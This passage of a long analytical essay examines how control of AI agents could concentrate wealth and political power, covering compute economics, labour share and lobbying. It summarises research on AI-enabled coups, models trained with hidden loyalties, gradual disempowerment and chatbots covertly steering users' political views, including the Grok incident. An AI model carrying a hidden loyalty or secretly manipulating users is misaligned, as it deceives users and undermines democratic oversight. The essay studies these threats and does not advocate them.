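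Outsiders never had the data and access they would need to run a different feed on the same platform. Gamba and colleagues conclude more broadly that organised challenge never formed around feeds, which is too strong if challenge includes political action such as passing a law or suing the platforms.

Robo-advisers, by contrast, started in an industry that already had strict rules. Companies such as Betterment and Wealthfront appeared in the United States between about 2008 and 2012. A customer answers questions about savings and goals, and the program assigns a risk level and buys a matching mix of funds. This made basic investment advice much cheaper.

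Researchers who tested robo-advisers between about 2018 and 2020 found that some questions had no visible effect on the customer's risk level, and that two companies could give the same customer the same level but very different investments. Defaults had a large effect on people's choices, and in one study those who had previously held only shares stayed at the default of 50% in shares. Some companies also earned money from their own funds or from customers' uninvested cash, so their advice could benefit the companies at the customer's expense.

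But advisers in the United States have a fiduciary duty to act in their clients' best interests. The public can comment on proposed financial rules, and courts can review the final ones. In Europe, the MiFID II rules made companies disclose more about how they judged a customer's tolerance for risk. Critics therefore had some information and a place to complain.

Regulation has not settled the argument. Gamba and colleagues argue that companies responded to MiFID II by shifting their discretion into the design of the questionnaires and the choice of default funds. The tests they cite show that companies still had a lot of discretion, but they are weak evidence that the rules caused a shift, because MiFID II took effect only in 2018 and the earliest tests may reflect what companies did before then. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed rules on conflicts of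 interest in advisers' algorithms, then withdrew them in 2025 after the industry objected.

### Three conditions for challenging a tool

Gamba and colleagues draw three conditions from these histories. First, outsiders must be able to see enough to judge, without the company's help, what a tool does. An ad blocker's volunteers could meet this condition just by looking at web pages. Second, outsiders need infrastructure the company doesn't control, so that they can act on what they know. Third, those who set the rules must give outsiders a formal way to challenge those rules.

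| Technology | Public information | Independent infrastructure | A way to challenge the rules | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad blockers | Yes | Yes on Firefox, reduced in Chrome | Yes for community lists, no for the Coalition's standards | Challenge survives on Firefox and is weaker in Chrome |
| Spam filters | At first, until filtering relied on private data | At first, but no longer enough without the data | At first, then mostly behind closed doors | Challenge collapsed as inboxes improved |
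| Feeds | No | No | No | Organised challenge never formed |
| Robo-advisers | Partly, because of regulation | No | Yes, through regulators | Challenge partly survives |

These conditions are plausible, but four cases can't establish a general law. Gamba and colleagues chose the cases knowing how they had turned out, then drew the conditions from them. In a fairer test, someone would judge whether new cases met each condition before learning their outcomes.

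It is also hard to tell from these cases which condition matters most, because spam filters lost all three during the same period and feeds never had any. Only the comparison between Chrome and Firefox comes close to changing just one condition. Robo-advisers don't fit the pattern well, because some challenge survived there without any independent infrastructure. Perhaps a strong regulator can make up for the lack of that infrastructure.

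Gamba and colleagues accept that other explanations work for particular moments, such as better classifiers for spam and security for Chrome's new interface, but argue that none explains all four histories. The four histories could, however, have different causes. Many Chrome users may have stayed because their ad blockers still worked, as the Frankfurt experiment suggests, or because changing browsers was a nuisance, and neither reason implies that they approved of Google's decision.

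The study gives examples of what would count against its theory. One is a technology whose users lost control of its infrastructure, information and goals together, then easily won it back. Another is a case where people kept up an organised challenge for a long time without the necessary information and infrastructure. These tests would be more useful if the study defined "easily" and "a long time", because a defender of the theory could otherwise dismiss almost any counterexample.

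### How agents differ from these tools

An ad blocker works only on web pages, but one agent can shop, search and manage someone's calendar. If most agents use the same protocol, a restriction in that protocol could affect all of these activities. A person who disliked Chrome's rules could switch to Firefox and keep the same bank and email account. Leaving a standard that shops, banks and email companies all used would be much harder.

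Companies have also organised the rules for agents much faster than those for ad blockers and spam filters. EasyList existed for five or six years before Adblock Plus began selling exceptions, and public spam lists existed for about eight years before the main industry forum appeared. The Model Context Protocol moved to the Agentic AI Foundation about 13 months after its release. Users had little time before then to develop their own ways of running it. However, the protocol is still easier to change now than it is likely to be later.

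Outsiders can see less of what agents do than of what ad blockers do. Anyone can open a web page and check whether an ad blocker has missed an ad. When a hosted agent recommends a hotel, usually only its provider can see the full record of the tools it used and the data it sent. A researcher could make test bookings, but would have to guess why the agent chose one hotel over another.

Agents could also help users get around restrictions that stopped earlier tools. Gamba and colleagues ask whether an ordinary person could have an agent build and maintain a browser that blocks ads the way Firefox can. Few people could do that work themselves, so a capable coding agent might make this kind of independent infrastructure practical for the first time. But a website could block the new browser, and a feed's owner could still keep its data private.

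The safety reasons for restricting agents are also stronger than those for restricting ad blockers. An ad blocker's mistake might break a web page, while an agent's mistake could empty a bank account. Some users would also direct their agents to attack other people. Gamba and colleagues say they studied whether users would have power over their agents, not whether that power would always be good.

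## How control of agents can concentrate wealth

A company that sells agents can spend its revenue on compute, use the compute to improve its agents or run more of them, and then sell more. If each round puts the company further ahead of its competitors, a small lead could grow until the company has most of the market, but several conditions would have to hold.

### From revenue to compute and back

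The company first has to turn revenue into more compute, which requires a supplier with chips to spare and either money left over after other costs or investors who will cover the shortfall. The extra compute then has to produce agents that customers can tell apart from cheaper ones. A bookkeeper who wants an agent to sort invoices may not notice that a new model is much better at mathematics. Customers also have to pay for the improvement before competitors match it.

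Anthropic went through these steps quickly in early 2026. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter. The company was then reportedly set to raise its quarterly spending on compute from about $3 billion to $6 billion. But Anthropic started the year with less compute than OpenAI, so its success is poor evidence that the company with the most chips wins.

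Whether a lead grows depends on how strongly extra compute raises revenue. Suppose two companies spend the same fraction of their revenue on compute, and one has R times as much compute as the other. Suppose this brings it Rᵉ times as much revenue, where e measures how well extra compute pays. In the next round, its advantage in compute will be

new ratio = Rᵉ

| Value of e | Starting ratio | After one round | After two | After three |
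|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |

The lead grows only if e is above 1. Sharp and colleagues give reasons why it might grow and why it might not. A company with more users collects more data, which can improve its agents and attract still more users. But for many tasks, extra compute brings smaller and smaller improvements, and customers may settle for a cheap agent that is good enough. A company that is behind can also use money from other sources to catch up, as Meta is trying to do with its advertising revenue.

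### When agents do the research

If agents could do AI research, a company could improve its models by running more of its own agents, without selling anything first. Faster research alone would not necessarily make the leader's advantage grow very rapidly, though many people expect it to.

Suppose a leader is four months ahead of a follower, and both progress at the same rate. The leader then builds agents that double its research speed. Four months later, the follower reaches the same point and doubles its own speed. By then the leader has made progress that would have taken eight months at the old rate, so the gap between their models has doubled. But the follower now needs only four months to cover that distance, so it is still four months behind.

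The wider gap could bring the leader many more customers during those four months. For the delay itself to grow, the leader would need another advantage, such as more compute for experiments or exclusive use of research agents better than any the follower could buy. The delay would shrink if researchers left the leader for the follower or the follower learned from the leader's published work.

Research agents also use chips that could serve customers. A company that moved half its inference capacity to research would have less to sell and would need investors willing to wait for returns.

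### How large a share the leaders could reach

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's tripled in 2025. If both leaders quadrupled their compute every year and the world's total kept tripling, their combined share would be

share after t years = starting share × (4/3)ᵗ

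It would double every ln 2 ÷ ln(4/3) ≈ 2.4 years.

| End of year | Starting from 15% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 15% | 20% |
| 2026 | 20% | 27% |
| 2027 | 27% | 36% |
| 2028 | 36% | 47% |
| 2029 | 47% | 63% |
| 2030 | 63% | 84% |
| 2031 | 84% | Impossible (112%) |

Starting from 20% of the world's AI compute, the two companies would be using all of it by about August 2031. The trend would have to end before then, because everyone else wants chips too. The rest of the world could still increase its compute 2.75-fold in the first year, but by only 28% in the fifth. Companies that earn billions from recommendation systems would probably outbid the two leaders long before that.

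Building more chips wouldn't remove the limit for long. Once the leaders had most of the compute, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if the world's total quadrupled too. Epoch AI calculates that capital spending on AI would then have to more than double every year, even as chips deliver more compute per dollar. Doubling annually from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, almost 8% of the world's current annual output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

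The time it takes for the leaders' share of computing capacity to double is very sensitive to small differences in growth. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over a recent year. At that rate, the leaders' share would double in 1.6 years if their compute grew fourfold a year, but in 4.8 years if it grew threefold. In November 2026, Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, though spending and compute don't grow at exactly the same rate.

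### A thousand agents against one

People who use agents could also gain an advantage over people who don't, or who have worse ones. Sharp and colleagues call this agentic inequality, and divide it into differences in availability (whether someone can use an agent at all), quality, and quantity (how many agents someone can run at once). Quality includes the agent's intelligence, speed and reliability, the tools it can reach, and its disposition, such as how aggressively it bargains. These differences can compound, because a company that can afford a better agent can often afford more copies of it.

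Suppose the small hotel in Lisbon is negotiating with a large tour operator over the price of 2,000 room nights a year. The hotel would accept €80 a night and the operator would pay up to €100. Two equally good agents might agree on €90. Sharp and colleagues cite studies in which a stronger agent consistently got better deals from a weaker one, so suppose the operator's agent gets the price down to €83. The hotel then earns €14,000 a year less than it would at €90. If the operator uses copies of the same agent to do this to 10,000 similar hotels, it gains €140 million a year.

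Now suppose the hotel sues the operator and has 30 days to search 200,000 documents. Both sides use the same model, and each agent can read 100 documents an hour. The operator's thousand agents would finish in two hours. The hotel can afford only one agent, which would read 72,000 of the documents (36%) by the deadline.

How much this matters depends on what the hotel needs to find. If it needs one particular email to make its case, an agent reading in random order has a 36% chance of finding it. If any one of five emails would be enough, the chance of finding at least one is about 89%. Three agents could read everything in time, so a fourth wouldn't help with the search. If the price of running an agent fell by two-thirds, the hotel could read as much as the operator.

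The operator could still use its spare agents to create work for the hotel, for example by sending a thousand requests for information a day when the hotel's agent could answer only twelve. A judge could prevent this by capping the number of requests. Drug discovery has no such natural limit, so a company that can run millions of simulations at once may keep gaining from extra agents.

The hotel might also be better off than before, even though the operator has more agents. Without an agent, the hotel might not have been able to pay anyone to read the documents, and might never have sued.

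### From wages to owners

Unlike a worker's wages, an agent's earnings go to whoever owns or rents out the agent and the compute it uses. Sharp and colleagues call AI systems that can run complex business processes by themselves "agentic capital", and warn that these systems could speed up a shift in national income from labour to capital.

Suppose a company pays £500,000 a year to people who answer customers' questions, and agents could do the same work using £100,000 of compute. Who gets the £400,000 difference depends on how much competition there is.

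| Competition | Who gets most of the £400,000 |
|---|---|
| Many suppliers of agents, and the company has many competitors | The company's customers, through lower prices |
| Many suppliers of agents, but the company has few competitors | The company's owners |
| Only one supplier with good enough agents | The supplier, which can charge almost £500,000 |

If chips were scarce, their owners could take part of the gain by raising the rent. In every case, the workers lose £500,000 in wages unless they find other jobs.

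The effect on workers' income depends heavily on whether they find other jobs. Suppose workers earn £60 billion of a country's £100 billion income, and agents take over work that paid £12 billion. If the owners of the agents and compute receive all of that money and the displaced workers find no other work, labour's share falls from 60% to 48%. If those workers instead find new jobs that pay £15 billion and add the same amount to output, total wages rise to £63 billion. But national income rises to £115 billion, so labour's share still falls, to 55%. This example assumes that the work sells for the same price when agents do it. If competition lowered the price, buyers would share the gain.

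Economists disagree widely about how much new income AI will create. Wachter and Wachter, in a paper on AI and growth, cite Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise productivity by only about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. He based it on individual tasks, before the agents now on sale existed. Wachter and Wachter's own model predicts long-run growth of about 7% a year on average, with substantial risk. At that rate an economy nearly doubles in ten years, so workers could lose a good part of their share of income and still earn more than they do now. If growth is as small as Acemoglu estimated, any large gain for owners would come mainly at other people's expense.

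Wachter and Wachter also find that the return on safe assets would rise by about half a percentage point, and the extra return on shares over safe assets by about 3 points. Someone with £100,000 in shares could then expect to earn £3,500 more a year, while someone with no savings would gain nothing from these higher returns. The result depends on assumptions about investors' attitudes to risk, and part of the extra return compensates shareholders for the chance of losing money. How much a shift of income to capital concentrates wealth also depends on who owns the capital, and the owners include pension savers as well as billionaires.

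Studies that Sharp and colleagues reviewed in 2025 had not found a large shift across the economy. Some found less hiring for junior jobs in industries exposed to AI, while jobs for senior workers held steady or grew. Others found that AI tools helped inexperienced workers most, which would narrow differences in pay. But those workers were using AI to help with their own work, and an agent that does the whole job may not help them at all.

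### Who makes money from agents now

Concentrated spending doesn't always lead to concentrated profit. A developer that spends $10 billion on compute makes its suppliers richer, but it profits only if its agents later bring in more than they cost. In late 2026 the two leading developers had very large sales but were losing money.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in that quarter but returned to an operating loss. Compute and infrastructure costs were more than half of that revenue. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, described a thriving business with a "$441 billion asterisk", referring to its commitments to future spending. Those commitments equal about six and a half years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

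OpenAI was doing worse. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company ended November with $50 billion in annualised revenue, about the same as two months before and 20% below its target. Its operating loss in its latest reported quarter was $13.5 billion, more than three months of revenue at November's rate. OpenAI replied that its advertising business was growing rapidly and that it saw new opportunities in cybersecurity.

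Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* concludes that OpenAI and Anthropic seem to make up most of the market for frontier AI. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues are harder to compare with each other because, when a customer buys through a cloud company, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue while OpenAI counts only its own share.

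The clearest profits are in chips. American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (2026) compares AI developers to gold miners, who may lose everything, and Nvidia to a shop that sells them picks and shovels. Nvidia has little competition and gets paid whichever developer wins.

Cloud companies also sell to many developers, but their position is less certain. *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, by the AI Now Institute, a group critical of large technology companies, argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are best placed to win in the long run because they can bear losses while demand for their data centres grows. But they still have to earn back their capital spending, which now takes up most of their operating profits.

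Some people can get rich before any of these companies earn a profit. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Buyers were paying for expected future profits. If those profits never come, early shareholders who have already sold will keep their gains, and whoever bought from them will bear the loss.

### Rivalry and falling prices

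OpenAI used more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025 but still lost ground to it during 2026, which counts against the idea that a lead in compute keeps growing by itself. According to Landymore, people inside OpenAI blamed its flat revenue on customers not increasing their spending after the disappointing launch of its newest model, GPT-6.2. The extra compute had not improved OpenAI's products enough for customers to pay more.

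*In AI, Bigger Firms Mean Faster Progress*, from AEI, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that the number of companies is a poor measure of competition because new products keep changing who is ahead. Anthropic's rise fits that argument well. But wealth does not spread very far when one company worth more than a trillion dollars overtakes another.

The companies are also less independent than they look. Tech Policy Press' *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* objects to deals in which cloud companies provide computing in exchange for shares. These deals tie the most promising developers to companies they might otherwise replace. Amazon, for example, gains from Anthropic's success both as its cloud provider and as a shareholder.

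Falling costs could spread the benefits. In MIT Sloan's *Who will own the AI agent economy?*, Ramesh Raskar of MIT compares AI today to computing when only large organisations had computers, and expects cheaper computing to give everyone their own agents. The economist Brad DeLong (2025) expects users to gain quickly from cheap AI, and profits to move from companies that make models to those that supply trusted data, provide reliable service or fit AI into customers' existing systems. A company that owns valuable data could then profit from agents without training a model.

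Companies that run AI agents can earn more even as the agents get cheaper. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the cost of computing was falling sharply but that usage was growing faster, so total spending kept rising. If the price of a task halves and customers buy three times as many, they get twice as much for each dollar and the seller's revenue rises by 50%. Users can gain a great deal while the sellers' share of national income grows.

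### What a crash would do

Heavy losses could also end in a crash, which some writers think would concentrate the industry further. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that dominant companies could absorb their rivals, as happened with American railroads, unless regulators act first. A developer with years of compute under contract can't easily cut its costs when revenue falls short. If investors also stopped lending to it, a richer company could buy its models and customers cheaply. Fewer companies would then own the remaining assets, even though shareholders overall would be poorer.

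After the financial panic of 1873, many American railroads went bankrupt and merged. Kshirsagar writes in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's railroad mileage. Yet farmers kept much of the benefit of reaching distant markets. The track lasted for decades, and regulators eventually limited what railroads could charge. Railroads also couldn't see which farms were most profitable, and had trouble going into farming.

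Kshirsagar, a lawyer at Princeton, thinks an AI crash would leave the public with less. He estimates that AI chips stay useful for only one to three years, so newcomers couldn't build a business on bankrupt companies' machines. Cloud companies can also see which of their customers' products are succeeding and launch competing ones, and no regulator caps what cloud companies charge. He expects only Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta to have enough cash to keep buying new chips.

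Kshirsagar may be too pessimistic about old chips. The rise in chip rents in early 2026 suggests that chips don't become worthless so quickly, though rents would fall in a crash. A university could run open-weight models on second-hand machines if it didn't mind waiting longer for results. Kshirsagar himself suggests that open-weight models could outlast a crash and help newcomers. The buildings and grid connections would last much longer than the chips.

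The hyperscalers, which are expected to survive, are also less secure than they were because AI now takes up so much of their profit. West (2026), a critic of the industry, told the US Senate's banking committee that AI construction increasingly relies on complex and opaque financing. If those debts went bad, the hyperscalers might be unable to buy other companies.

If one of them tried to buy a failing developer, competition authorities could block the sale to keep the developer's models out of a larger company's hands. But if no other buyer came forward, the developer's customers could lose their agents.

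## How control of agents can become political power

A ruler needs soldiers and police to enforce decisions, officials to carry them out, and workers to produce the wealth that pays for both. These people can refuse, which limits what the ruler can do. AI agents that did their work could remove that limit, and whoever controlled the agents could gain a kind of power that presidents and company heads lack today.

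*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and that those forces can overthrow a government or stand aside while others do. But the need for people has never been a perfect check on state power, since states that relied entirely on people have committed genocide.

Agents could weaken the check that comes from needing many people to cooperate, because copies of one model usually respond to the same order in the same way. Suppose an illegal plan needs the cooperation of 20 officers, any one of whom could stop it, and each has an 80% chance of going along. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 go along is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If copies of one model replace 15 of the officers, the copies count as roughly one decision. If the model also has an 80% chance of going along, the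 chance that the model and the remaining five officers all do so is about 0.8⁶, or 26%. If the copies replace all 20 officers, the chance rises to about 80%.

Real officers influence each other, so the true difference would be smaller. Agents could also be a stronger check than people. If the model's developer had trained it to refuse such orders 99% of the time, the plan would have only a 1% chance of succeeding, even with no officers left. Once agents replace people, whether such a plan succeeds therefore depends largely on who trains the model and decides which orders it refuses.

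### Three risk factors for a coup

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* in 2025 for Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. The paper is about AI far more capable than any that existed then. Such AI would outperform top human experts at strategy, weapons design and hacking, and could control robots that replace soldiers. The paper identifies three risk factors that would make a coup easier, even in an established democracy.

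One route to political power is an AI workforce openly loyal to a single leader. A head of state is often the formal head of the armed forces, and so has a respectable reason to ask that military AI obey presidential orders. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army buys robots in a hurry during a crisis with a rival country. The robots' developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. Deciding which comes first could be hard, because in a constitutional crisis the authorities disagree about what the law requires.

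An AI system could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an army or a ministry while working for someone else, most likely an executive at the company that built it. Forethought considered this very difficult to do unnoticed in a well-known model in 2025, because it would take a lot of technical work by people who might object. If agents did most of the research at an AI company, fewer people would be able to notice. Methods for detecting hidden loyalties should improve, but outside auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are checking, or too little access to its models.

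The last is exclusive access to very strong capabilities. As costs rise, fewer companies may be able to afford to develop the most advanced models, and a government might merge the remaining projects for security. Access could also narrow within a company. Researchers need its best models to do their jobs, but if agents replaced the researchers, only a few executives might still have access. Restricting the release of a dangerous model can be sensible, but it also lets the people who already have access use it before anyone else.

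These risk factors depend on different parts of the infrastructure.

| Risk factor | What it depends on | Who controls that |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to one leader | The model's training, and the system that determines whose orders agents accept | The developer and the institution using the agents |
| Hidden loyalty | The model's training, and outsiders' access to inspect it | The developer |
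| Exclusive access | Compute and unreleased models | Owners of chips and frontier developers |

Downloading an open-weight model would stop its developer from switching it off, but would not remove a loyalty the developer had already trained into it. Compute matters most for exclusive access. By the earlier estimate, the chips OpenAI used for inference at the end of 2025 could run about 17 million agents at once, so an executive who could redirect 1% of those chips could run about 170,000. Those agents could not have replaced an army, but much more capable agents might not need more chips. Shopping sites and shared protocols have little to do with any of the three.

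Forethought also describes a slower kind of takeover, in which a head of state uses loyal AI agents in government for surveillance, censorship and propaganda, and gradually weakens the courts and the opposition. This might not require robots, since agents that work only with documents and data could do much of it.

### When institutions stop needing people

People can lose power without anyone planning a takeover. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't function without people. For over a century, about 60% of US national income has gone to workers, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. States that needed educated workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

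In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, companies adopt agents because their competitors do. Wages shrink as a share of income, and governments come to rely on taxes from AI profits, which gives them less reason to educate their citizens or keep them content. Agents also take over policing and administration, so strikes and refusals to cooperate have much less effect. Elections continue, but politicians depend on agents to draft laws and explain existing ones.

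The main historical comparison is with rentier states, whose governments live largely on income such as oil revenue. These governments depend less on taxpayers and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so strong institutions can survive a government's reduced dependence on taxes.

The change in tax revenue would also have to be very large. In the invented country described earlier, agents took over a fifth of paid work and labour's share of income fell from 60% to 48%. If the government taxed all income at the same rate, wages would still provide almost half its revenue. Many of the people receiving profits would also be citizens who could vote.

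Kulveit and colleagues argue that if voters tax AI companies and share out the money, this could move the problem elsewhere, because people would rely on payments from a government that no longer needs their work. Companies that profit from replacing workers can also spend some of those profits on influencing policy and public opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues think much of the power lost in this way could end up with AI systems that no one effectively oversees, rather than with a small group of people. But agents depend on chips and training, so the people who control these would probably keep more influence than everyone else as long as they understood what the agents were doing.

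Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this kind of scenario includes only the feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out people who notice what is happening and organise against it. There is already some evidence of such resistance. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026.

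Kulveit and colleagues expect people to resist, but think competition between companies and between countries will wear them down. The ballot measures can't settle whether that prediction is right, because voters still had jobs at the time and governments still needed their taxes. But the measures do show that people are likely to oppose the early stages.

### Steering opinion through agents

A company might try to use its AI to change voters' minds. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. People noticed quickly, but a more careful company could influence its users more subtly.

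*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports that seven models, tested on 19,145 people, were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But people in studies like this have agreed to take part in a survey, whereas someone asking an agent to plan a holiday may never mention politics.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against each person's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The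 other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert steering moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction. The 95% confidence interval ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect on this question could have been zero. On a more sensitive scale combining three questions, the effect was very small but probably real. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points (95% confidence interval 16.9 to 24.9).

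The covert chatbot had few chances to make its case. The researchers chose basic income because it relates to everyday subjects such as jobs and money, and after five weeks they added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Even so, the subject never came up for 40% of the group. Among those who heard the chatbot's argument, the estimated effect was still only about a fifth as large as that of the open conversation. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings heard more of these arguments but did not change their minds more.

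The lasting effect of an open conversation may also be smaller than 21 points, because Velez and colleagues measured the effect immediately afterwards. In a separate test, a chatbot presented social media favourably to people who had been asked to discuss it. About 60% of the effect remained three weeks later.

A small effect could change many votes if a gateway has millions of users. Suppose 10 million people vote in a referendum and 4 million of them use the same agent. The agent's owner wants a yes vote, and half of the agent's users already plan to vote yes. If covert steering changes the minds of 1% of the other 2 million, 20,000 votes move from no to yes. The gap between the two sides changes by 40,000 votes, or 0.4% of the total, which is enough to decide only a very close referendum. At the top of the study's range, the gap would change by about 1.5% of the total.

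If those 2 million people all had the open conversation, and its full effect lasted until polling day, 420,000 of them would switch. But the owner would first have to get all 2 million to discuss politics with an agent they use to book travel.

This calculation assumes that the experiment's result applies to a real vote, and it might not. People have firmer opinions about well-known candidates than about basic income, so steering their votes should be harder. Participants were also paid to use the chatbot often. But the chatbot's steering was deliberately restrained and came only from hidden instructions. A company could train a model to be more persuasive, or keep steering its users for years.

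Agents could also influence people by leaving things out. An agent that summarises the news or sorts its user's email could hide a scandal or a campaign's message without arguing for anything. Velez and colleagues didn't test this. An outside auditor could use test questions to check whether an agent gives slanted answers, but might find it harder to discover what the agent had left out of one person's inbox.

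Steering users can also hurt a company's business. People in the covert group were more likely to say that the chatbot seemed biased, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. That might discourage a company with many competitors, but it is less of a deterrent for a gateway whose users would lose years of stored preferences by leaving.

### Lobbying and elections

AI companies also try to influence governments directly. Washington lobbyists received a record of almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other large technology company.

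Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). It spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter, when it lobbied on subjects including export controls and AI safety standards. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) describes another rise across the industry in the third quarter, when stricter regulation looked more likely. These figures don't measure whether the lobbying succeeded, and a company may lobby for rules that benefit the public as well as itself.

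People and companies in the industry also funded two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on American elections if they act independently of the candidates. One, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. The other, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

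AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. The largest fight was a Democratic primary in New York. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote a state AI safety law, and that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

After that, the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, examined federal election records in late October and found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". She lost, as did most Republicans either network supported in close races. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam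 Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

These results are evidence against the idea that a rich industry can simply buy elections. The two networks opposed each other, and many voters were angry about data centres and jobs. But the $79 million was less than 1% of what Anthropic alone spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, so the companies could afford to spend much more. Money may also have more influence outside elections, since few voters follow the details of a technical standard and a politician in a safe seat may remember who contributed.

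A company can also gain political influence without winning over voters if a government comes to depend on its agents. A company that supplies AI to a military, for example, might have more influence over a war than over an election. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was partly about how much say a supplier should have over military uses of its model.

### Competitors, courts and armies

Several developers now have models of similar ability, which makes it harder for any one of them to dominate a country. If one company's agents attacked a government's computers, the government could use another company's agents to defend them. Forethought accepts that the danger would be much greater with a single leading developer, but argues that a leader might extend its advantage by buying more chips or lobbying for rules that hold its competitors back. So far, leads have been less secure than this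 suggests. OpenAI started 2026 with more compute than Anthropic but lost ground to it that year.

Competition between suppliers gives less protection against a head of state. A president who wanted loyal agents could demand the same terms from every company and buy from those that agreed. Models from different suppliers would then obey the same person.

Courts and armies still depend on people, which is a strong objection to any scenario where control of agents becomes political power in the near future. A court can't enforce its own rulings, but officials usually follow them. After a judge suspended the ban on Claude in March 2026, for example, the US government made Claude available to its agencies again. Soldiers in established democracies rarely support coups, partly because they expect other soldiers to stay loyal.

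Forethought reasonably replies that an army wouldn't have to be fully automated for a coup to succeed. Some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions because the rest of the army didn't intervene. But the remaining soldiers would still have to stand aside, and they might be less willing to do so for a leader who had just replaced their colleagues with machines.

### Slow adoption

Even very capable agents may take a long time to change how a country works. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but people and organisations to change more slowly. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and his colleagues see institutions as a source of stability, though one that needs serious reform, and expect highly capable models to remain widely available.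 If they are right about availability, exclusive access to such models would be harder to keep.

Armies have even more reason than hospitals to adopt agents cautiously, since a faulty weapon could kill their own soldiers. Procurement rules, training programmes and officers who want to keep their jobs would also slow adoption. The delay would give legislatures and courts time to decide what agents may do and whose orders they must follow.

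But an army that fears losing a war may not wait to automate. Forethought expects rivalry between countries to push armies towards automation, especially in a crisis, when warnings about a coup could seem speculative. Slow adoption also wouldn't rule out the gradual scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, though it would give people more time to respond if they chose to use it.

The weakest step in the argument is that armies and governments would give agents the jobs of people who can refuse orders, and would let one leader or company decide whom the agents obey. Capable agents exist, and a few companies control much of the infrastructure they run on, but no country has replaced its army or most of its officials with agents. The argument would become much stronger if an army created units that could act without any person's agreement, or if a government bought agents that put a president's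 instructions above the law.

### When a loss of power becomes permanent

Concentration of power can be harmful without being catastrophic. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that handing decisions to AI doesn't by itself permanently disempower people. They may still have the right to overrule the system, something to replace it with, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The loss of control would be permanent only if every realistic way of regaining it disappeared.

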